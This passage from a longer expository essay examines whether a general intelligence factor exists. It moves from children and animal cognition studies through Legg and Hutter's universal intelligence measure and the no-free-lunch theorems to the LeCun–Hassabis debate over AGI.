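These results show that adults aren't better at everything, but they don't establish that children have a separate kind of intelligence. Children may do better simply because they have had less time to form assumptions. Suppose adults give the combination rule a 5% chance and children give it 30%, and both then see evidence that is five times as likely if the rule is true. By Bayes' rule, adults should now give it 21% and children 68%. Both groups reason the same way, and the children do better only because the unusual rule is true. Gopnik accepts that experience makes assumptions harder to overturn. The experiment with rewards and penalties is better evidence of a difference in exploration, because the children kept gathering information despite the penalties. The evidence for a third kind of intelligence in old age is weaker, and consists mostly of observations about how grandparents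 pass on stories and skills.

Even if Gopnik is right about the trade-offs, a g factor could still exist among children of the same age. Suppose four-year-olds average 60 on a test of exploration and 40 on a test of focused planning, while adults average 40 and 60. Within each group, both tests have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.5. If we combine equal numbers of children and adults, the correlation becomes −0.25, because the difference between the groups outweighs the pattern within them. Among the four-year-olds, better explorers still tend to be better planners. To challenge g, Gopnik would need to show that children who explore more than their classmates do no better, or do worse, on other tests. Her experiments compare age groups, so they don't address this.

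Gopnik's argument is also compatible with a broad capacity to learn. In her account, childhood exploration supports learning about everything from physics to psychology and culture, which sounds like general intelligence in the sense of how efficiently someone learns. But she rejects the idea of "one magic thing" that we have more or less of at different ages, as she tells the podcaster Sean Carroll in *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*.

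Younger children do better on the task with combinations of blocks, which is a good objection to mental age. Binet's scale could not include this task, because a better score would indicate a younger mind. A test made only of tasks that older children do better will make the mind seem to grow as a whole, whether or not it does. Still, Gopnik grants that adults do better than children on almost all laboratory tasks. She attributes this partly to the tasks, which nearly always have a goal and so favour people who are good at pursuing one.

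## General factors within animal species and between them

Psychologists can look for a g factor in any species if they can give enough of its members the same battery of tests. But animals don't understand instructions, so experimenters have to motivate them, usually with food, and teach them each task. Flaim and Blaisdell needed 84 days on average to take a pigeon through four tasks. Most animal studies therefore use only a few tasks and a few dozen subjects.

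### Mice

In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists found positive correlations among the test scores of mice, rats and chicks. But most of these tests were mazes, as Burkart and colleagues note, so the common factor may be only a sense of direction. Starting in 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues used a more varied battery, in which mice learned to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, run a maze, tell odours apart and navigate in a pool of water. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

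Flaim and Blaisdell report that the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance in several of these experiments. Across all the group's studies listed by Burkart and colleagues, the range is 26–44%. Human batteries give similar figures but usually contain more tests. With fewer tests, as in the mouse studies, the same share reflects weaker correlations. For five equally correlated tasks, 38% and 43% correspond to correlations of only 0.23 and 0.29. In a small sample, chance correlations also enlarge the first component.

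Chance can't be the whole explanation, since Matzel's group found a general factor that accounted for 38% of the variance in performance in a combined sample of 241 mice. When 78 of these mice took two extra spatial tasks, a spatial factor also appeared, similar to one of the broad abilities beneath g in humans.

Charles Locurto and colleagues used different tasks and found less evidence of a general factor. In one study of 60 mice, the first factor accounted for only 19% of the variance, and they concluded that there was no g. In a later study, they did find a general factor, but only after removing measures of activity and anxiety from the analysis, which was reasonable because those measures aren't cognitive.

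### Dogs, monkeys and chimpanzees

The most thorough study of dogs is by Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*. They gave 129 pet dogs a battery of tests that took about an hour. In one task, a dog earned sausage only by doing something it hadn't done before. In another, it had to find the open side of a box with food inside. They retested many of the dogs and dropped two tasks, following a pointing hand and paying attention to an object, because the dogs' scores on them were too inconsistent.

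Five measures remained after they also dropped one that was unrelated to the others. All five correlated positively with one another, and a common factor accounted for 30% of their variance. This fell only to 28% when they removed the effect of age, which might have explained the factor because many of the dogs were old. The measures formed two groups, solving problems independently and learning from rewards, which correlated at 0.47. Among 72 retested dogs, a model with a general factor above these two abilities fitted better than a model with two unrelated abilities or one with only a general factor.

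This is good evidence that the two abilities are correlated, but weaker evidence for a general factor. With only two broad abilities, a factor above them merely restates their correlation. To test whether a single factor explains the correlations among broad abilities, researchers would need at least four of them, for the same reason that Spearman's tetrad differences require four tests.

The evidence from monkeys comes from small samples. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 30 rhesus macaques in which one factor accounted for 48% of the variance on six tasks. Scores on this factor fell steadily with age, so it may partly reflect age differences. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks and found a general factor but no narrower ones.

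Two teams tested chimpanzees on much the same set of tasks and reached opposite conclusions about whether they have a general factor, g. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks and found a spatial factor and a second factor that mixed physical and social tasks, but no g. William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks and found a g factor. They estimated its heritability at 53%, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

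Burkart and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to statistical methods. Herrmann's team assigned the tasks to domains in advance, while Hopkins's team derived the groups from the data. The choice of axes matters too, as it did in Gould's dispute with Spearman's successors. When Hopkins and colleagues rotated the axes to follow clusters of similar tasks, the general factor seemed to disappear from their data. Even before rotation, the tasks' loadings on that factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

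### Birds

Bird studies are smaller still. Among 16 wild New Zealand robins, the first component accounted for 34% of the variance on six tasks. This rose to 45% when the researchers left out both a task that mainly required movement and the birds that had a favourite colour. In two studies of bowerbirds, whose males build structures of sticks to attract females, the first component accounted for 27.5% of the variance among 21 birds and 44% among 11. Males with higher general scores had more success in mating in the first study but not in the second.

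Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons aged 1 to 18. The birds learned which pictures went together, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, adapted when the rewarded colour changed, and pecked a circle as soon as it lit up. The memory task produced two scores, one for how well a bird told the colours apart and one for how quickly its memory faded.

With all the tasks included, two components of similar size appeared, and neither had all positive loadings. The reaction-time task conflicted most with the others, loading at −0.41 on the first component midway through training. Without it, every remaining score loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for 44–45% of the variance. But a second component remained, and the picture task loaded mostly on it. The picture task's loadings on the first component were only 0.25 midway through training and 0.16 at the end.

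There were good reasons to doubt the reaction-time task, which may have measured how fast a bird moves more than how fast it decides. But removing a test that correlates poorly with the others will usually make a general factor look stronger, as Shalizi's simulation showed. Two of the four remaining scores also came from the same task. With 22 birds, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, and no correlation between tasks remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Flaim and Blaisdell call the component "g-like" but acknowledge that the sample was too small. Their study is at most weak evidence for g in pigeons.

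### The average correlation

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they describe as relatively weak support for general intelligence.

They also criticize the field's reliance on PCA and similar methods, which can give spurious results when misapplied. For example, if five tests all correlate weakly with one another, at 0.185, the first component still explains 35% of the variance, which a researcher might report as a g factor nearly as large as the human one.

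A component also doesn't show which abilities are related or why. Poirier and colleagues recommend mixed models, which can keep the abilities separate and estimate the relations between them at several levels at once. In a case study that included data on the animals' kinship, this approach revealed genetic associations that the usual methods would have missed.

A low average correlation doesn't prove that animals lack a general factor, because unreliable tests also lower correlations. If the tests had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the average to 0.37. Unreliability is a real concern here, since *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that pheasants' scores were mostly weakly correlated even across similar learning tasks. When tests of the same skill correlate weakly, tests of different skills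 are unlikely to correlate strongly. Researchers can distinguish a weak general factor from poor measurement only by testing the same animals repeatedly, as Bognár and colleagues did.

### Motivation, boldness and simple learning

A general factor could also come from something other than cognition. If some animals are hungrier than others, they will try harder on every task with a food reward, and the factor will measure appetite. Burkart and colleagues give an example from marmosets and tamarins. Females seemed better than males at solving problems, but females of these species are keener on food, and males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the animals were attending to the test, the males did just as well.

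Boldness could also explain the general factor, since a bold animal approaches a strange device sooner and has more chances to learn how it works. Matzel's group investigated this by taking 21 further measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Fear, overall activity and physical ability did not explain the general factor, but exploration correlated with it. In later experiments, the group made mice explore more, either with a drug that reduces anxiety or by letting them spend time in new places, but the mice's general scores didn't improve. This is strong evidence that exploration does not produce the factor, though the mice that learn best may also explore more.

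The dogs' general scores correlated at 0.47 with activity and 0.46 with a preference for new objects. But when Bognár and colleagues added these traits to their model, the links between the cognitive tasks did not weaken. Boldness is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for such links in mice or dogs, but the question is open for most other species.

In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues' review, Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that a general factor in animals may instead reflect how quickly they form associations. Most animal tasks involve trial and error, so a bird that forms all associations quickly will learn both which colour and which place leads to food. They propose calling the factor *a*, for associative learning, until someone shows that it is more than that. To test this, researchers could train every animal to the same standard and then give it a single trial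 with something new. If the same animals do best on several such problems, learning speed alone can't explain their success.

Whether *a* would count as general intelligence depends on what the term means. A general talent for forming associations is a kind of learning efficiency. But in people, simple learning is only weakly related to g, so *a* and human g may be quite different abilities.

Harmful mutations could produce a general factor even in animals whose skills are entirely separate. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out in another commentary that random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse. A mutation that affects several skills will therefore tend to lower all of them, and animals with more such mutations will do worse at all of these skills. Arden and Zietsch predict that researchers will find a g factor in most species, including those with no general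 intelligence. If they are right, finding g in one more species tells us little about how its mind is organized.

Studies can also miss a general ability that exists. If two abilities correlate at 0.3, a study of 22 animals has only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. Differences in experience can also hide the connection. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools readily see a stick as a possible tool, while those from other communities do not. Two equally able chimpanzees may therefore become expert at different things, making their scores on different tasks seem unrelated. Burkart and colleagues recommend testing animals with similar upbringings and avoiding tasks that depend heavily on past practice, such as tool use.

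### From a factor to a capacity

Burkart and colleagues agree that a factor alone does not establish general intelligence in the sense of reasoning and flexible behaviour. They propose several further tests, and list which of them researchers had applied by 2017:

| Question about the general factor | Applied to rodents? | Applied to primates? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it correlate with executive functions, such as attention? | Yes | Only between species |
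| Does training executive functions raise it? | Yes | No |
| Does it correlate with brain size? | Yes | Only between species |
| Is there evidence that natural selection has favoured it? | No | Yes |
| Do high scorers transfer solutions from one kind of problem to another? | No | No |
| Does it predict success on very difficult tasks? | Yes | No |
| Does it predict success in real life? | No | No |

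In mice, general scores correlated most strongly with selective attention, measured by having the mice follow one kind of cue and ignore another. They correlated less with how much a mouse could remember at once, and only weakly with how long it could remember. In another experiment, mice with higher general scores were better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones.

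Working-memory training also improved the mice's general scores. This would be important evidence for a general capacity, but the two experiments used only 29 and 26 mice, and similar training has not convincingly improved reasoning in people.

Locurto argues that measures of attention and memory only add more cognitive tasks to the battery. Human g also predicts outcomes outside the tests, such as school results, and he knows of nothing comparable in animals. The two bowerbird studies disagree about mating success. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a link with a more basic outcome, but this supports g only if the link comes from what the tasks have in common. A mouse might live longer because of one useful skill, such as remembering where its shelter is.

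Franck Ramus doubts that a general capacity is needed to explain any of this. Many genes affect several properties of the brain, and each property affects several mental abilities, so he expects a g factor in probably every animal with a nervous system. He thinks the separate abilities need an evolutionary explanation but their correlation does not. A link between g and attention can't refute his view, because attention may be just one of the many things that help with several tasks.

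The most informative test is probably whether animals with high general scores are better at applying what they learn in one domain to a very different one. This tests flexibility directly, whereas hunger, harmful mutations and quick learning can all make scores correlate even without flexibility.

### Three imaginary species

A general factor within every species does not imply one between species. Suppose researchers test three species on memory and tool use, and the average scores are:

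| Species | Memory | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 2 |

Suppose that within each species, memory and tool-use scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5. Members of species A that score 3 on memory will then average 8.5 on tool use, compared with 8 for those that score 2. In all three species, animals with better memories tend to be better tool users. But the species averages correlate at −1, because the species with better memories are worse at using tools.

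If we mix equal numbers from each species, the correlation becomes (0.5 − 6)/(1 + 6), or −0.79. Combining four-year-olds with adults reversed the correlation between exploration and planning in much the same way. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

In a PCA of the three averages, the first component would account for all the variance. But memory and tool use would have loadings of opposite sign, so the component would separate memory specialists from tool-use specialists rather than rank species by general ability. A large first component is evidence for a species-level factor (G) only if the loadings are all positive.

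Conversely, if the species averages were (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), and the two abilities were unrelated within each species, there would be a G without a g. The two factors can also have different causes. For example, individual mice may differ because of harmful mutations, and species because of the environments they evolved in.

### Comparing primate species

Two kinds of data suggest that real primates are more like the second example than the first. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined laboratory results from 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task, such as reaching around obstacles and using tools. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single G correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes outperformed all the other primates.

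Simon Reader and colleagues instead collected published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as insects inside wood) in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance. If the five measures were equally correlated, their average correlation would be 0.56, far higher than the average that Poirier and colleagues found. We would expect a higher figure, because a lemur and a chimpanzee differ more than two chimpanzees do, and averaging over many animals removes much of the noise.

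In 2014, Heitor Fernandes and colleagues found a factor that explained almost 62% of the variance, but they used largely the same reports, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also found that abilities with higher loadings on G varied more between species and had evolved faster. They inferred that natural selection had acted mainly on G. Arden and Zietsch object that natural selection can't act directly on a statistical factor, only on whatever real traits underlie it.

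The best evidence for G is that Reader's scores correlate with Deaner's. The two sets of data have different weaknesses, so a mistake in one is unlikely to produce the same ranking in the other. Studies that test individuals of several species on one battery have given G less support. One study of 99 animals from seven primate species and another of 23 great apes found neither g nor G. Burkart and colleagues reply that such studies include too few species, and that those species are too similar in general ability for G to stand out. This is plausible, but it means that the evidence for G comes mostly from comparisons of very different primates.

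### Reports from the wild

Counts of reported behaviour depend on how much attention a species has received and how many animals were in view. David Shuker and colleagues write in their commentary that researchers have tried to correct for the first but not the second. Suppose animals in two species are equally inventive, each finding a new way to feed once in 1,000 hours. In 1,000 hours of watching, observers will record about 10 inventions in a group of 10 and 50 in a group of 50. The same applies to deception and tool use, so all three counts will rise together as group size increases.

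Differences in how species live could also produce a G. Primates that eat leaves generally live in smaller groups, have smaller home ranges, and have less need to use tools or find hidden food than primates with a mixed diet. They will therefore score low on several measures at once, even if each measure reflects a separate skill that evolved for its own purpose. Good depth perception and nimble hands also help with many tasks, though few people would call them intelligence.

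The five behaviours may also overlap too much to reveal a general ability. A chimpanzee that copies a new way of fishing for termites with a stick has arguably shown social learning, extractive foraging and tool use at once. Laboratory tasks avoid much of this overlap, which is another reason to give weight to the agreement between Reader's results and Deaner's.

If the ancestor of all the great apes became better at many tasks, its descendants may have inherited the improvement, and counting each of them as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence. Reader and colleagues therefore also used methods that account for evolutionary relationships among species.

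### Brain size and self-control

Species with higher G also tend to have larger brains and more self-control. Evan MacLean and colleagues measured self-control with several tasks. In one, food sits inside a clear cylinder, and the animal must go to the open end instead of reaching straight for it. Burkart and colleagues compared these results with Deaner's G and found that one accounted for about 66% of the variance in the other, after allowing for evolutionary relationships. The analysis had only 11 data points, but the two measures came from separate data. Self-control is an executive function, so this is the kind of evidence Burkart and colleagues want.

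A link between G and brain size is harder to interpret because, as Arden and Zietsch note, a larger brain could improve many separate abilities without making any of them general. Among people, brain size is only modestly related to intelligence, and Matzel and Bruno Sauce add that Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. Parrots and crows have small brains, but Irene Pepperberg cites research showing that their forebrains contain at least as many neurons as those of primates with much larger brains. Neuron counts may therefore be a better guide than size, but they don't show whether G is a single capacity either.

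### Specialists and the ladder of nature

Birds that store food have an excellent memory for where they hid it, but this doesn't make them better at unrelated problems. Skills that people group together as general intelligence can also vary independently. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina cite studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour was independent of inventiveness, problem-solving ability and brain size.

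Species can be specialists even when G is strong. If one factor accounts for 65% of the differences between species, 35% is left for particular talents. But because some species are specialists, predicting how a species will do on a new task from its general score alone is risky, especially if its way of life depends on that task.

Robert Sternberg objects to ranking species at all, because he thinks it reflects the old idea of a great chain of being, with humans at the top and every other kind of animal in its place below. Evolution is a branching tree, and living chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 300 million years, and Matzel and Sauce think general intelligence may have arisen more than once. Sternberg would judge animals by how well they solve the problems they face, such as finding food and avoiding predators. Arden and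 Zietsch also urge caution about rankings, because abilities that suit one species may not suit another.

Researchers can measure G without believing that species form a ladder, because G only summarizes how species did on certain tasks. But the choice of tasks can change the ranking. In the example with three species, each species averages 5 across one memory task and one tool task. If the researchers add a second tool task with the same scores as the first, species A averages 6, B averages 5 and C averages 4. Adding a second memory task instead would reverse this order. When scores on different tasks have strong positive correlations across species, the ranking depends much less on the mix of tasks, so G is most useful where specialists are rare.

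Sternberg's alternative has a similar difficulty. Every living species copes with its own problems well enough to have survived. There is also no obvious scale for comparing a bat's hunting with an elephant's search for water.

### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. On this view, if a fish fails a test that a monkey passes, the reason may be that the fish can't see the stimuli well, can't make the required movement, or doesn't want the reward. Macphail called such influences contextual variables. Researchers can't conclude that the monkey is more intelligent until they have ruled these out.

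Colombo and Scarf (2020) review the hypothesis in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* and accept the criticism that, without an agreed definition of intelligence, nobody can measure it well enough to say whether species differ. They would rather compare specific abilities that researchers can define and measure.

Burkart and colleagues reply that contextual variables affect some tasks less than others. In reversal learning, an animal first learns that one stimulus leads to food and another does not. Once it chooses correctly and reliably, the experimenter swaps the two and records how quickly it adapts. An animal with poor eyesight may need longer for the first stage, but by the second it has already shown that it can tell the stimuli apart and wants the food. In marmosets, how long they took to learn the first rule did not predict how well they adapted to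 the swap. Reversal learning was also the task most strongly related to Deaner's G.

This makes Macphail's hypothesis less plausible but doesn't refute it, because an animal might adapt slowly to a change in colours and quickly to a change in smells. Locurto argues that a fair comparison would have to repeat the task with sights, smells and textures in every species, and he doubts that anyone will do so much work.

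## Intelligence as success across all possible environments

Any test that researchers choose for a fish and a monkey will suit one animal's senses and habits better than the other's. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by including every environment that a computer could simulate, the widest range they could use. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, such as a fly, a person or a program, and they combine an agent's results across all these environments into one number.

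### The measure

On each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent what to do, so it has to find out what earns rewards, much as a dog does when a trainer gives it treats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up on 64% of tosses, and an intelligent agent will notice this and start guessing two.

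The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment gives out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on one particular idealized computer, called the reference machine.
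- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random digits has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

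There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and agents that expect simple patterns will likewise do well in the environments with the largest weights.

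A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. If it gives full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing will succeed.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would have a very low universal intelligence, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. It would score higher still if it also recorded its own last two actions, because it could then learn to alternate between them where that brings more reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

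Universal intelligence is defined without reference to a population, since an agent's reward depends only on the agent and the environment, and an environment's weight depends only on the environment and the reference machine. Legg and Hutter wanted this because an IQ compares a person with a group, and any group of machines would keep changing as technology improved. A thousand identical clones would all have the same universal intelligence, even though nobody could extract a g factor from their scores. The factory's devices, which had a strong general factor, would score about as badly as Deep Blue.

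### Two environments and two reference machines

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits. Their weights are 2⁻¹ and 2⁻³, or 1/2 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.425 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.2 |

A scores more than twice as high as B, but only because the environment where A does better is the simpler one. Which environment is simpler depends on the reference machine. In most programming languages, the rules of chess take up pages of code, but someone could design a language in which a single command sets up the game. On a machine that describes the second environment in 1 bit and the first in 3, the weights swap, so B scores 0.425 and A scores 0.2, even though neither agent has changed.

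A reference machine can run another's programs with the help of a translation program, so the complexities measured on the two machines differ by at most that program's length. But each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translation program allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

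Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They examined AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

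A reference machine can make AIXI fail by giving 99.9% of the total weight to a single environment. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter, who call the measure "entirely subjective", also proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

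These machines are contrived, but a defender who wants to allow only "natural" machines needs a definition of the word, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines with short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Agreeing on one simple machine would give every agent a definite score, but the choice would be a convention, much like deciding how many points the vocabulary section of an IQ test should carry.

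One way to avoid weights would be to rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Across all computable environments, no agent outranks another by this rule, because wherever two agents first act differently, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another that does the opposite. On an ordinary test battery, the positive manifold keeps rankings fairly stable when the weights change, but there is no guarantee of a positive manifold across all computable environments.

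The use of Occam's razor to weight environments is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weights. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that adding up the results at all assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another.

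### A definition that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. To find an environment's complexity, we would have to rule out every shorter program that might describe it. However long we waited, some of those programs would still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities of any kind, though nobody can check for all of them. If they instead defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could design a patterned sequence that passed. This is a good defence of the definition as theory, but it doesn't give anyone a way to compare the intelligence of a crow with that of a chatbot.

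A practical test would have to sample some environments and use a computable substitute for K. One candidate counts a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that runs for centuries no longer counts as simple. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, uses this substitute to grade letter puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. People have taken the C-test with plausible results, but Legg and Hutter object that it only asks test-takers to spot patterns, not to act. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to approximate the full measure, including environments that respond to the test-taker's actions. Any such approximation still depends on the choice of reference machine.

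### No free lunch

Some critics argue that universal intelligence is impossible in principle because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. According to the theorems, every method of learning or searching, even one designed to fail, performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of looking for the lowest point of a landscape. If a method that always heads uphill is compared with one that heads downhill, its wins and losses, weighted by size, balance out across all possible landscapes.

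Predicting the last digit of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s shows why. A predictor that always repeats the second digit is right for four of the eight possible sequences (000, 100, 011 and 111), and one that always switches is right for the other four. Any other rule also gets half of them right, because each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. The same is true of longer sequences. If all sequences are equally likely, then even after a million 0s the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains, equal weights mean that past data provide no evidence about new cases.

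Now suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences share the remaining half equally. The predictor that repeats is right with probability 1/2 + 2/12, or 2/3, and the one that switches is right with probability 1/3. A slight preference for regular sequences is enough to make one method better than the other.

The real world has regularities. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe the exact condition under which all methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. Any rearrangement of a problem's values must produce another problem in the set. For landscapes, this means that if we cut a map into tiny squares and shuffle them, the result must be as likely as the original. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because they have slopes, so neighbouring points usually have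 similar heights. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) finds that the datasets people care about also have regularities and can be compressed, while almost no dataset drawn with equal probability from all possible ones can be compressed much. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even before training, which helps to explain why the same kind of network can learn from very different data.

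The theorem therefore shows that no agent does better than the rest when every possible problem counts equally, including all those in which experience doesn't help. It doesn't rule out general agents. Legg and Hutter answer the objection in the same way, pointing out that their weights aren't equal.

But rejecting equal weights doesn't show that any particular agent is general either. Wolpert never claimed that all problems are equally likely, and uses equal weights only as a mathematical tool. His point is that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, so anyone who recommends a method must assume something about those problems. Knowing that the world isn't uniform doesn't tell us which method suits it. Wolpert says that attempts to refute the theorem with Kolmogorov complexity also just assume a particular set of weights. This agrees with Leike and Hutter's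 finding about universal intelligence.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* summarizes his argument that people use the term for human-level intelligence, even though human intelligence is highly specialized. For example, people are terrible at chess compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible moves. LeCun said people seem general to themselves only because "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025). He added that there are many mathematical arguments for this.

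Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealized computers that can carry out any computation), so in theory they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Although people play chess imperfectly, he was more impressed that they had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

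Hassabis is right about the distinction. LeCun's examples show that humans aren't good at everything, but few people who call humans generally intelligent believe otherwise. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a related argument that we can use the term "general intelligence" without drawing an exact boundary, because humans are paradigm examples of it and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.

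The problems nobody can imagine also support LeCun's case less than they seem to. Suppose a panel has ten switches and a lamp. The switches have 1,024 possible settings, and the lamp can be on or off for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible ways to wire the panel. People could work out only a minute fraction of these from a few hundred examples. But in nearly all the rest, the lamp follows no pattern, so no other mind could work them out either. LeCun's case is stronger for problems that do have a pattern, such as chess, which machines play better than people do.

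Hassabis's argument about Turing machines is weaker than his distinction. A laptop with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything computable, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. The relevant standard is how much an agent can learn with the time, memory and data it has. People may do very well by this standard, but his argument doesn't show that they do.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

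Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors proposed replacing the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superhuman adaptable intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper proposes measuring it by how fast a system learns new tasks, not by how many it can already do.

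Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people are not general in his sense or in the universal one. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention. They also deny that Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human chess player ever, is objectively good at chess, since programs that play far better are now easy to write. Legg and Hutter had used chess to make nearly the opposite point, that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Both observations are correct, because the first is about how well people perform at one task and the second is about how readily they adapt to another, which is what Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want to measure.

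Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that every popular one fails. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which would need an endless list of tests. François Chollet's definition, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, is close to their own, but they think it inconsistent to call this general while admitting that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They consider universal intelligence infeasible, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem and partly because an agent with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks.

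The argument about energy assumes that the agent divides its energy equally among tasks. An agent could instead spend half of it on the simplest task, a quarter on the next, and so on, without ever running out. It could also learn something once and use it in many tasks. A finite agent still can't do well at everything, but a measure can be useful even if no agent can get a perfect score. The objection that universal intelligence can't be computed is much stronger.

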